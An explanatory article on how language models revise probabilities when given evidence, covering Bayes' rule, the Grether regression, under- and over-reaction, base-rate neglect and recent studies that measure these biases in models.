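# Separating the errors language models make when they update beliefs

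## Belief updating, Bayes' rule and what counts as a model's belief

Belief updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. A doctor does this when a test result comes back, and a language model does something comparable when a user pastes a document into the conversation and the model's answer shifts. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives how far the answer should shift. People usually shift by a different amount, and language models often do too.

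A reasoner that updates its beliefs by the wrong amount may be making any of several errors. It may give all new evidence too little weight, or disregard what it knew before. It may discount evidence only when the evidence contradicts its earlier view, or only when the news is bad. These errors can look identical in a single answer, so psychologists and behavioral economists have spent some sixty years devising ways to separate them in people. Researchers now use the same methods on language models.

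### Bayes' rule in odds and log-odds

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Take two rival claims, A and B, exactly one of which is true. The prior is the probability of A before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability of A after it. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

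The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true. Most research works with the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), or log-odds for short, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio

On the log-odds scale, 0 means A and B are equally likely, positive numbers mean A is more likely, and negative numbers mean B is more likely. A given piece of evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever they start, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. For example, evidence that is four times as likely under A as under B raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, but from 0.8 only to 0.94.

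For example, urn A holds 20 red balls and 80 blue ones, and urn B holds 80 red and 20 blue. An experimenter picks urn A with probability 0.8 and urn B otherwise, then draws one ball at random from the chosen urn, and it is red. The prior odds on A are 4 to 1. A red ball is four times as likely to come from B as from A, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. The posterior odds on A are 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5. In log-odds, the same update is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0.

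### From conservatism to the Grether regression

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips began giving people problems of this sort. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which subjects usually revised their probabilities less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Phillips and Edwards called this conservatism.

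In a typical problem, one urn holds 70% red chips and another holds 70% blue. One urn is chosen at random, and twelve draws from it give eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at around 70% or 80%, but the right answer is 97%. The four surplus red chips should add 3.39 to the log odds, and someone who answers 70% has added only 0.85, the correct amount for a single red chip. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, the reissue of a 1968 essay, suggested as a rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to move as far as one should take them. That amounts to multiplying the log-likelihood ratio by between 0.2 and 0.5.

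Kahneman and Tversky (1973) later reported what looked like the opposite in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everybody read the same five sketches and gave a probability that each man was an engineer. We don't need to know how strongly a sketch points to engineering, because its likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels when their odds are compared. The second group's odds should therefore be 5.44 times the first group's. The second group's average answer was 55% and the first group's was 50%, an odds ratio of about 1.2. Taken at face value, those averages mean that people gave the prior roughly 12% of the weight it should have had.

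The subjects did understand the base rates (the shares of engineers and lawyers in the set). Without a sketch, the two groups correctly answered 70% and 30%. When they read a sketch that Kahneman and Tversky wrote to be uninformative about the man's job, the median answer in both groups was 50%.

Psychologists had thus found that people gave their priors too much weight in some experiments and ignored them in others. In *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, the economist David Grether (1980) restated the psychologists' prediction that people ignore base rates within a more general model that allowed for both results. He tested it in a new experiment because he thought the existing evidence had flaws. People ignored base rates when they were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but the evidence was less clear for the other participants.

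What lasted was the model. In its usual form, the Grether regression, it is Bayes' rule with a multiplier on each term:

posterior log-odds = c + beta × prior log-odds + alpha × log-likelihood ratio

Researchers pose many problems, record the answers, and find the values of c, beta (the prior weight) and alpha (the evidence weight) that best fit those answers. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025) calls this model the most popular one for empirical work on updating, partly because an ordinary linear regression can estimate it.

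Conservatism (alpha below 1) and base-rate neglect (beta below 1) don't contradict each other, because a person can have both at once. As Chan and colleagues note, the two biases push in opposite directions, so the stronger one determines whether a person seems to move too little or too far. They can also cancel out. A reasoner with alpha and beta both at 0.5 gets the red ball example exactly right, so a researcher who checked only that answer would miss both biases.

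### The extended equation

Alpha treats all evidence alike, and some of the most interesting suspicions about people and models are that they don't. Adding two terms takes care of this:

posterior log-odds = c + beta × prior log-odds + (alpha + kappa × D + gamma × B) × log-likelihood ratio

D is 1 when the evidence contradicts the prior and 0 otherwise. B is 1 when the evidence is bad news for an outcome that the reasoner prefers and 0 otherwise. A Bayesian reasoner has alpha and beta at 1 and has kappa, gamma and c at 0. Each bias is a departure from one of those values:

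- Under-reaction is an alpha below 1, so that evidence moves the log-odds too little; above 1 it is over-reaction.
- Base-rate neglect is a beta below 1, so that the prior counts for too little; above 1 it is prior overweighting.
- Prior-consistent weighting is a kappa below 0, so that evidence against the prior counts for less than equally strong evidence in its favor.
- Asymmetric updating is a gamma other than 0; below 0, bad news counts for less than good news.
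- A constant lean is a c other than 0, which pushes every answer toward the same claim whatever the prior and the evidence.

The term "confirmation bias" is best avoided here, because some writers use it for a beta above 1 and others for a kappa below 0. A beta above 1 inflates the prior even when the evidence agrees with it, while a negative kappa has an effect only when the evidence disagrees with the prior.

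If a model answers 0.6 to the red-ball problem, where the right answer is 0.5, its posterior log-odds are 0.41 instead of 0. With everything else at its Bayesian value, this error could come from an alpha of 0.71, a beta of 1.29, a kappa of −0.29 (since the red ball contradicts the prior), a gamma of −0.29 (if urn A is the one that pays a prize), or a plain lean of 0.41 toward A. An alpha of 0.5 combined with a beta of 0.79 also gives 0.6, so a model that underweights its prior can appear too attached to it. To separate the parameters, an experimenter has to vary the prior, the evidence and the prize independently over many problems.

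*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) shows why the type of bias matters, using the example of a voter who reads political posts on social media. If the voter has confirmation bias, posts that match their earlier views keep their vote the same. A voter who neglects prior information might instead change their vote on hearing the actual base rate.

The same paper shows how leaving biases out of a model of updating can change its results. Gonzalez-Fernandez had laboratory subjects guess the share of red balls in an urn from two rounds of draws. When the model included only two kinds of error, the group as a whole showed both over-reaction and base-rate neglect. When it included a broader set of biases, only the base-rate neglect remained. This is a reason for some caution about the extended equation too. The most common bias among individual subjects was the hot-hand fallacy,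 reading too much into a streak, and the equation has no term for streaks. If a language model has this bias, the equation will attribute its effects to some other parameter.

### Weights that describe behavior

Gonzalez-Fernandez describes such parameters as part of an "as-if" model. They summarize how answers depart from Bayes' rule but don't explain what produces the departure. The regression therefore gives no evidence that the reasoner actually computes the log-likelihood ratio, multiplies it by 0.3 and adds it to the prior.

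Different errors can produce the same alpha. Edwards thought that people read each chip correctly and know how much evidence it provides, and that their conservatism comes mostly from combining the chips badly. Someone else might undervalue every chip but combine them perfectly, and both people could have an alpha of 0.3. A language model could also have an alpha of 0.3 because it barely registers the evidence, or because it works out the right answer and then reports a more cautious number.

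The weights are also not fixed traits. Chan and colleagues showed their subjects grids of 100 black and white squares, with the share of white squares serving as the prior. The subjects saw some grids for a quarter of a second and others for up to thirty seconds, long enough to count. After the quick look, they put less weight on the prior and more on the signal that followed. In theory, the average posterior should not depend on how sure people are of the prior, as long as the average prior stays the same. So an estimate of alpha or beta describes a reasoner in one kind of task and may not hold in another.

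### Reading a belief off a language model

In the urn experiments, people report their beliefs. It is less obvious what to record as a language model's belief, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and these are probabilities about text. A readout is a method for getting from these to a probability for a claim. The three kinds in use are based on token probabilities, numbers the model states, and another model's interpretation of the text.

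Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use token probabilities to define a model's credence in p, meaning how strongly it believes p. Their definition considers the model's possible replies to the question "Is it the case that p?" The credence is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" or "indeed", divided by the total probability of replies that either assent or dissent. If assent gets 0.45 and dissent gets 0.15, with the other 0.40 going to replies that dodge the question, the credence is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. They exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p" so that one can check separately whether the confidence a model expresses in words matches its credence. They admit that the definition captures only revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie.

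A stated number is what the model writes when the prompt asks for a probability. It is easy to collect and needs no access to the model's internals, but it differs slightly from a credence. Hofweber and colleagues point out that believing very strongly that Paris is in France is not the same as believing there is a 99% chance that it is.

When a model writes free text with no number in it, a second model can read the text and judge what probability it expresses. This method suits long answers and written-out reasoning, but it adds the second model's errors to the first one's.

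For measuring updates, a model's belief is the probability that one of these readouts gives. The prior is the readout before the evidence is added to the prompt, and the posterior is the readout afterward. Readouts also introduce distortions, some of which can be mistaken for biases.

### Whether the norms apply at all

Hofweber and colleagues consider whether norms of rationality such as Bayes' rule apply to language models at all. They distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate a norm of rationality, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. Their case for calling some language models arational starts from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false, but a daydream is not. If a model was trained only to predict text, its internal states work as they should when they help predict text,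 whether or not they are true. The training text, most of it from the internet, often contradicts itself, so a model that gives more than 50% to both a claim and its negation may be reproducing its training data faithfully. On this view, there seems to be no reason to require such a model to be coherent.

They answer that further training can change what a model's internal states are for. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes part of that purpose, and a known argument from accuracy then applies. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Scored by squared distance from the truth, where lower is better, it gets 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, get 0.405 and 0.605. The coherent pair scores better in both cases, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to prefer it.

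This defends coherence at a single moment, but on updating, Hofweber and colleagues side with the doubters. They hold that Bayesian updating is not yet a norm for many current models, even truthful ones, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. When engineers retrain a model or edit a fact into it, they change it from outside, and the model is not responding to a reason.

That point is fair for retraining and editing. It seems weaker for evidence in a prompt, where the weights stay fixed and the model is given new information to take into account. A model that runs a program and reads the error message is getting something much like evidence. But this argument rests on a resemblance, and a skeptic could still reject it.

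A more modest reply does not require models to have beliefs. People act on the probabilities a model expresses, and so does software that lets a model decide whether to go ahead with a step or check with somebody first. A barometer has no beliefs either, but if its needle moves half as far as it should, it misleads anyone who relies on it. The argument from accuracy also applies to any user who adopts the model's numbers and wants them to be close to the truth. This is enough to call an update wrong and to ask in which direction it is wrong. Calling the model irrational or dishonest would take a further argument about how it arrived at the number.

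## Under-reaction and over-reaction to new evidence

To tell whether a reasoner under-reacts to evidence (alpha below 1) or over-reacts (alpha above 1), a researcher has to know how much the evidence should have changed the reasoner's beliefs and rule out other errors that can make an update too large or too small.

One of those errors, a misweighted prior, makes it hard to interpret *Steering the Herd* (2025), a simulation of model agents that learn from one another. Its agents over-reacted to the occasional positive signal when the group's belief had been growing more negative. If the prior is 0.1 and a positive signal is 80% accurate, an agent that answers 0.40 instead of the correct 0.31 could be overweighting the signal (an alpha of 1.29) or underweighting the prior (a beta of 0.82).

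### Measuring alpha at an even prior

The ambiguity disappears if both claims start at 50%. The prior log-odds are then 0, so beta has nothing to multiply. Evidence can't contradict a prior that favors neither claim, so kappa drops out too, and so does gamma if the reasoner has no stake in the answer. This is what remains of the extended equation:

posterior log-odds = c + alpha × log-likelihood ratio

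If half the signals favor claim A and half favor the other claim, a constant lean toward A enlarges as many updates as it shrinks, so it doesn't bias the estimate of alpha.

With an even prior, the right answer after one signal is the signal's accuracy. Alpha is therefore the log-odds of the model's answer divided by the log-odds of the signal's accuracy. If a model reports 0.66 after a 60%-accurate signal, its alpha is 0.663/0.405, or about 1.64. If it reports 0.80 after a 90%-accurate signal, its alpha is 1.386/2.197, or about 0.63. The same model can over-react to the weak signal and under-react to the strong one.

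It is hard to assign such a model a single alpha. The mean of the two values is 1.13, which looks like mild over-reaction. A Grether regression on the same two answers gives 0.66, which looks like severe under-reaction. The regression estimate is lower because strong signals lie further from zero and largely determine the slope. A researcher who tested only 60%-accurate signals and another who tested only 90%-accurate ones would reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Researchers therefore need to test several known signal strengths and should report alpha for each.

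### People's alpha falls as the evidence gets stronger

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, ran this design on 500 people. A computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. The subjects knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck, and gave the percent chance that it came from each deck. The experimenters varied the decks to produce 16 signal strengths, with cards ranging from 50.5% to 95.3% accurate.

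People over-reacted to signals less than 60% accurate and treated the very weakest as if they were twice as strong as they were. From about two-thirds accuracy upward they under-reacted. The estimated switching point was 64%. The average answers fit a simple curve, in which alpha equals 0.88 × S^(−0.24) and S is the size of the log-likelihood ratio. The curve implies the following answers at an even prior:

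| Accuracy of the signal (the right answer) | Answer on the fitted curve | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 60.9% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 68.5% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 75.6% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 83.3% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 0.68 |

Augenblick and colleagues attribute the curve to imprecise perception. People have only a rough sense of how strong a signal is, so they shift their estimates toward the typical strength, overestimating weak signals and underestimating strong ones. In line with this, people who did better on a short test of careful thinking made smaller errors in both directions.

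The result also helps explain why conservatism once looked like a general law. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of more than 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, none of which used a signal less than 60% accurate. In Edwards's experiment with 70/30 urns, the accuracy of each chip as a signal was also above the switching point. His subjects also saw twelve draws, and Augenblick and colleagues found in a separate part of their experiment that people react too little to the number of signals. An alpha estimated from a long series of draws therefore mixes the effects of signal strength and the number of signals.

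Averaging over people can mislead, just as averaging over signals can. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) sorts human subjects into types. For one type, the data are consistent with a constant of 0 and weights of exactly 1 on both the prior and the evidence. Another type gives answers too close to 50%, whether the correct probability is above or below it. A single alpha for the whole group would describe neither type. Pooling several language models, or several prompts for one model, could cause the same problem.

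### When the model has to judge the strength itself

In the card experiment, the strength of a signal can be calculated from numbers on the screen, and current language models can do well at this kind of problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds of fictional proteins and experiments with randomly chosen probabilities, so that they could calculate the correct posterior and no model could have memorized it. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models, however, computed the posterior exactly, and an exact match across varied problems means an alpha of 1.

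Most evidence comes without a stated likelihood, so the model has to judge how strong it is. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests this by swapping the track records of different sources and measuring how much the models' judgments change. A ledger of the relevant facts had a limited effect. When the prompt also gave a rule for how the track record should count, the effect of the swap rose from about 25 to 64 percentage points in one comparison, and from 18 to 65 in another. A model like this can have a low alpha for reliable sources even when it has all the information it needs, because it doesn't give more weight to a source with a good record.

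Asking a model for the missing likelihood may be unreliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a direct request for the log-likelihood ratio produced inflated numbers that often had the wrong sign.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) instead infers the likelihoods from the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of the evidence, then computes the correlation between the updates these likelihoods imply and the updates the model makes. This is a reasonable test of whether the two are related, but it can't reveal alpha, because the correlation would still be 1 if every update were exactly half the right size.

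The measured size of a model's reaction also depends on the readout used for its confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), stronger evidence raised the confidence that models stated and the confidence implied by sampling many answers, but it didn't raise their token probabilities. Alpha would be near 0 if estimated from token probabilities, but well above that with another readout. Some readouts also compress probabilities toward the middle, which can look like under-reaction.

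### Averaging evidence instead of adding it

Bayes' rule adds up the log-likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence. A reasoner might average them instead, and this is a different error from under-reaction. Suppose claims A and B start even, and a 90%-accurate signal for A arrives, followed by an independent 60%-accurate signal, also for A:

- A Bayesian reasoner goes to 0.90 and then to 0.93.
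- An under-reactor with an alpha of 0.5 goes to 0.75 and then to 0.79.
- A reasoner that averages what each signal would justify by itself goes to 0.90 and then down to 0.75.

The under-reactor moves too little, but never in the wrong direction. The averager becomes less sure of A after getting more evidence for A.

One signal at an even prior can't separate these errors. A reasoner that averages a 90% signal with a 50% prior answers 0.70, the same answer an alpha of 0.39 would give. To detect averaging, an experimenter needs a second signal or an uneven prior. If the reasoner treats its last answer as the new prior, a drop after supporting evidence also shows that beta is below 1, because a positive alpha can't lower the probability of a claim that the evidence supports.

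*Fooling Yourself* (2026) finds something close to averaging in people. After a signal that carried no information, some participants reset their probability to exactly 0.5. Participants also over-reacted to informative signals, so a low alpha doesn't explain the resets. In the card experiment, 96% of answers to an uninformative card were exactly 50%. This doesn't count against the finding that people reset, because the prior was even, so 50% was both the correct answer and the answer a reset would give.

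Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that it can be reasonable to become less confident in a claim after seeing weak evidence for it, if the evidence comes from someone who is trying to persuade and would show their best evidence. If a prosecutor presents only a weak argument, the jury can infer that there is no stronger one. Their model of a listener who reasons this way fit people's judgments better than the alternatives they tested.

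In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested language models for order effects using transcripts of real trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split the transcripts into separate pieces of evidence and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how strongly each one supported guilt. Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, then acted as the court. They received the evidence in three rounds, without the ratings, and chose whether to convict after each round. The evidence most favorable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

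Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and they were higher overall when the strong evidence came first. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a violation of Bayes' rule, under which the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. The violation persisted when they told the models to update like Bayesians.

Part of that pattern is compatible with Bayes' rule. Under the rule, order can't matter once the model has seen the same evidence in both conditions, which happens only in the third round. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the strong evidence came first and in 22% when the weak evidence came first, but it had read different evidence in the two conditions.

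The fall in convictions isn't clear proof of averaging either. The later items were the least favorable to conviction, and some may have favored the defendant, in which case the model was right to become less sure. Barnett and colleagues' explanation could also apply, because the prosecution presents the evidence in the game. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models discount later evidence that conflicts with their first impression. That could explain why the strong-first order leads to more convictions, but it would make the fall in convictions smaller.

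A cleaner test would use only evidence that supports guilt. Cheng and colleagues filtered the trials in roughly this way for another experiment, but in that experiment they told the models to judge the evidence by how well it fits into a story. The study also does not identify alpha. A model rated the strength of the evidence, and its ratings correlated at 0.62 to 0.65 with those of human checkers, but the true likelihood ratios of testimony from 1800 are unknown.

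### Two economic signals at once

*Bridging Expectation Signals* (Wang and Liu, 2026) also studies how models combine evidence. It starts from the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements that gives more weight to more precise measurements. Its "behavioral" version of the filter lets the weight on the prior differ from its correct value and lets the two signals interfere with each other.

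In 720 trials, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played either a household forecasting its income growth or a chief executive forecasting profit growth, with a baseline expectation of 3%. The models then received one piece of news about the household's or company's finances and one about the national economy, each either plus 5% or minus 5%. They gave more weight to the news about the household or company.

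Wang and Liu also found a negative interaction between the signals, and they conclude that a second source weakens the weight on the first. Their conclusion resembles averaging, which doesn't fit the forecasts well. A negative interaction lowers the forecast whenever the signals agree, so it shrinks the response to two good signals and enlarges the response to two bad ones. In the household role, for example, GPT-4o's forecast rose 4 points from 3% to 7.0% after two good signals and fell 8 points to −5.0% after two bad ones. A stronger reaction to bad news could explain this pattern just as well. If the models were averaging the numbers, their forecasts after two good signals would also have stayed between 3% and 5%, but they were higher in five of the six combinations of model and role.

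No trial had only one signal, so the experiment can't directly show what adding a second one does. It can't identify alpha either, because the prompts give no information about how reliable the news is. If personal income news predicts next year's income better than national growth does, giving it more weight was correct. The baseline was also 3% in every trial, so the experiment can't separate the estimated weight on the prior from a constant bias in the forecasts.

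### Forecasts that change with the news

In practice, a wrong alpha would matter most in forecasting, where the right size of an update is also hardest to know. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses human forecasters as the standard. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a news article. When somebody commented on a question, Yuan and colleagues searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, rated their confidence from 1 to 10 with and without the article. Yuan and colleagues then compared the change in the models' confidence with the change in Metaculus's combined forecast.

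Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often get the direction right but move too little, though their results on direction are weaker than this suggests. The models agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in only 21% to 35% of cases, while random guessing among the three options would get 33%. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. The larger models tended to answer that the forecast should stay the same, which is the best sign of under-reaction in the study.

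The measures of size can't distinguish under-reaction from over-reaction, because they are squared errors. If the crowd moves ten points, a model that doesn't move at all and a model that moves twenty points get the same score. The answer scale also has steps of about ten points, so when the crowd moves three points, a model can only overshoot or stay where it is, and the scoring counts staying as getting the direction wrong.

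The crowd is also an imperfect standard, because the forecasters may have read much more than one headline and may over-react or under-react themselves. The true strength of the news was therefore unknown, and EvolveCast doesn't identify alpha.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. Every model got the same collection of news reports and current market prices. Many models forecast well, but they absorbed information more slowly than the markets as events neared resolution.

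The evidence is usually strongest at that point, so we would expect a reasoner whose alpha falls as signals get stronger to lag there. The models could also lag because they misread their sources, which Yang and colleagues list as a separate weakness, or because traders knew things that the reports left out. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a bundle of news reports, so these results can't distinguish a low alpha from the other explanations.

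Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found the opposite error. Their paper is mainly about fake articles, but they also tested their forecasters with genuine news on 500 questions, only 15% of which resolved "yes". News raised the average forecast of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 0.33 to 0.49 and worsened its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, from 0.159 to 0.250. Forecasting 15% for every question would have scored 0.127. They also report that the average forecast of their small models rose with the number of articles retrieved, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five, and that a prompt stressing base rates halved this bias.

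Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence. That would fit the human tendency to over-react to weak signals, since an article that merely discusses a possible event is weak evidence about whether it will happen. But an alpha above 1 exaggerates updates in both directions, and these forecasts mostly went up. Even when Lu and Zhang added five articles written to be balanced, the average forecast rose by another 3 to 7 points, depending on the forecaster. This looks more like a bias toward "yes" triggered by any coverage. The strength of the articles was unknown here too, so the study can't show how much of the error comes from alpha.

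News articles also overlap. Five reports based on the same press release are worth little more than one, and a reasoner that counts them as independent will update too far. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* corrects for this by allowing a weight below 1 on each piece of evidence. When articles overlap, an alpha below 1 per article can be exactly right. Double counting may explain some of the error that Lu and Zhang found. When they had the model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, though that was still worse than using no news.

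Other researchers work around the missing likelihoods by checking updates against later outcomes or later beliefs. Two 2026 papers that did this, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* by Igoe, Grand and colleagues and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found that models over-react to experimental results. Language models therefore do not always make the small shifts reported for EvolveCast.

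## Base-rate neglect

A reasoner with base-rate neglect (a beta below 1) gives its prior too little weight. If its beta is 0.5 and it has no other bias, it answers 0.33 to the red-ball problem instead of 0.5.

If the prior is 0.8 in every problem, the Grether regression can't estimate beta, however many answers it includes. The prior term is the same number each time, so the regression can't separate it from the constant c. If the two add up to 0.69 where Bayes' rule gives 1.39, beta may be 0.5 and c zero, or beta may be 1 and c −0.69, which means the reasoner leans toward urn B.

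Varying the prior doesn't help if the evidence varies along with it. Suppose the prior and the evidence always favor the same urn, each by 4 to 1. The prior log-odds then equal the log-likelihood ratio in every problem, and the regression can recover only the sum of alpha and beta. Someone with a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of 1.5 would get every answer right. Real questions are often like this, because a claim that is likely to begin with tends to attract supporting documents. Experimenters avoid the problem by pairing every prior with every piece of evidence, as Kahneman and Tversky did with their personality sketches.

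### Stated base rates and a model's own prior

In studies of language models, "prior" can mean a base rate stated in the prompt or the probability the model itself gives before it sees the evidence. Researchers can easily vary a stated base rate independently of the evidence, but they have to measure the model's own prior because they can't set it.

The choice matters because the two can lead to different betas. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had small open models continue sentences about a coin flip and recorded the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model leaned toward heads. The researchers then added a sentence saying how often the speaker's coins land on heads. Models without instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever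 rate the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was close to 0% or 100%.

A model might give heads 70% whatever base rate the prompt states, then see some flips and update from 70% exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Its beta is near 0 if we use the stated rates as the prior and 1 if we use the model's own probabilities. The stated base rate never affected the model's probabilities, which is a different fault from dropping the base rate when evidence arrives. To tell the two faults apart, a researcher needs to measure the model's probability after it is given the base rate and before it sees the evidence.

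Whether a model appears to neglect base rates can depend on how its belief is measured. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told Llama-3.1-8B that a source had reported a coin's probability of heads. The model's stated estimate followed the reported rate almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99, but the probability it gave to heads as the next token hardly moved, with a slope of 0.01. The stated estimate would suggest that the model accepts base rates completely, while the next-token probability would suggest that it ignores them. When the prompt listed 64 tosses instead, the next-token probability followed them with a slope of 0.74 and the stated estimate with a slope of 0.02.

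### The evidence-integration law

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of how much weight models give their own prior. They studied what happens when a model that already leans toward an answer receives a proposed answer from a tool or a user. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127.

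They first gave the model the problem alone and recorded the probability it assigned to each of several answers. This distribution, q, is the model's prior. They then gave it the same problem with a proposed answer and recorded the new distribution, p. Their evidence-integration law relates the two:

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ(y))

Here y is any possible answer, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The evidence tilt, φ, is the boost the message gives to the proposed answer, and is 0 for every other answer. The exponent 1+a determines how much the prior counts. An exponent of 1 leaves the model's earlier preferences intact, and 0 erases them.

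Taking the logarithm of the odds between the proposed answer and the true one gives:

log(p(137)/p(127)) = (1+a) × log(q(137)/q(127)) + φ(137)

This has the same form as the Grether regression, with 1+a as beta and the tilt in place of alpha times the log-likelihood ratio.

For a Bayesian reasoner, the prior weight 1+a equals 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior q by the likelihood of the message, which depends on the source and not on what the reasoner believed beforehand. Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time and, when the answer is 127, one in a hundred of its errors is 137. It is then 0.9/(0.1 × 0.01) = 900 times as likely to show 137 when the answer is 137 as when the answer is 127. A model that first put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of 127 should end up at 9 to 1 in favor of 137. With a prior weight of 0.4, its initial odds shrink to about 6 to 1, and it ends up at about 143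 to 1 in favor of 137.

Kawada and Kellis estimated the prior weight by showing a model various wrong answers to the same problem, some with much more prior support than others. The prior weight is the slope of the final log-odds on the prior log-odds. In nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the slope on arithmetic problems was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was also below 1 on the other kinds of problem, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics, though it varied a lot between kinds of problem within a model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on the logic puzzles.

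In all nine models, the weight on the prior was lower when a tool proposed the answer than when a user did. The weights ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 for tools and from 0.30 to 0.85 for users. Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its prior log-odds when a user proposed the answer and none when a tool did.

Another of their findings is that a model accepts a wrong answer more often when it already gives that answer a high probability. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. This is consistent with base-rate neglect, because any beta above 0 has this effect, and a Bayesian reasoner would show it more strongly than these models do.

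A Bayesian could also produce a slope below 1 in this experiment. The slope compares different wrong answers, and some may be more natural mistakes than others. If a model expects the source to make the same mistakes it would, it will expect the source to give tempting wrong answers more often, so a report of one is weaker evidence that it is correct. If the probability of each error were proportional to q^0.6, for instance, a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 0.4. This probably isn't the whole explanation. A person's slips should resemble a model's more closely than a calculator's do, so the slope should be lower for users, but the experiment found that it was higher.

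The law is also only approximate for answers that nobody proposed. Showing a model 137 raised the probability of nearby values too, but under the law, the message raises only the probability of 137. The size of the tilt can't be converted into an alpha, because the prompts didn't establish how reliable the sources were.

### How the discount compounds

If a model discounts its current belief whenever a message arrives, its original prior fades quickly. Apply the law twice, and the first result becomes the prior for the second message:

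p ∝ (q^(1+a) × exp(φ₁))^(1+a) × exp(φ₂) = q^((1+a)²) × exp((1+a)φ₁ + φ₂)

After n messages, the original prior has a weight of (1+a)^n. If each update gives the prior a weight of 0.4, the original prior's weight is 0.16 after two messages and 0.064 after three. Earlier messages also lose weight. After three messages, the first has 0.16 of its original weight, the second has 0.4 and the third still has its full weight.

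The order of the evidence therefore matters, and the latest message gets more weight. Suppose a reasoner with a beta of 0.5 starts at an even prior and gets two 80%-accurate signals, one for claim A and one for claim B. A Bayesian would end at 0.5 in either order, but this reasoner gives A a probability of 0.33 if the signal for B came last and 0.67 if the signal for A did. The discount can also make supporting evidence lower the reasoner's confidence. If the same reasoner is at 0.90 and gets a 60%-accurate signal in favor of the claim, it drops to 0.82, much as a reasoner that averages its evidence would.

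Kawada and Kellis checked this with pairs of messages on 300 arithmetic problems per model. As the law assumes, the second message's effect depended on the model's belief after the first message and hardly at all on its original prior. When two messages agreed, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect, compared with a predicted 47% to 91%. Later messages also had more effect, as predicted.

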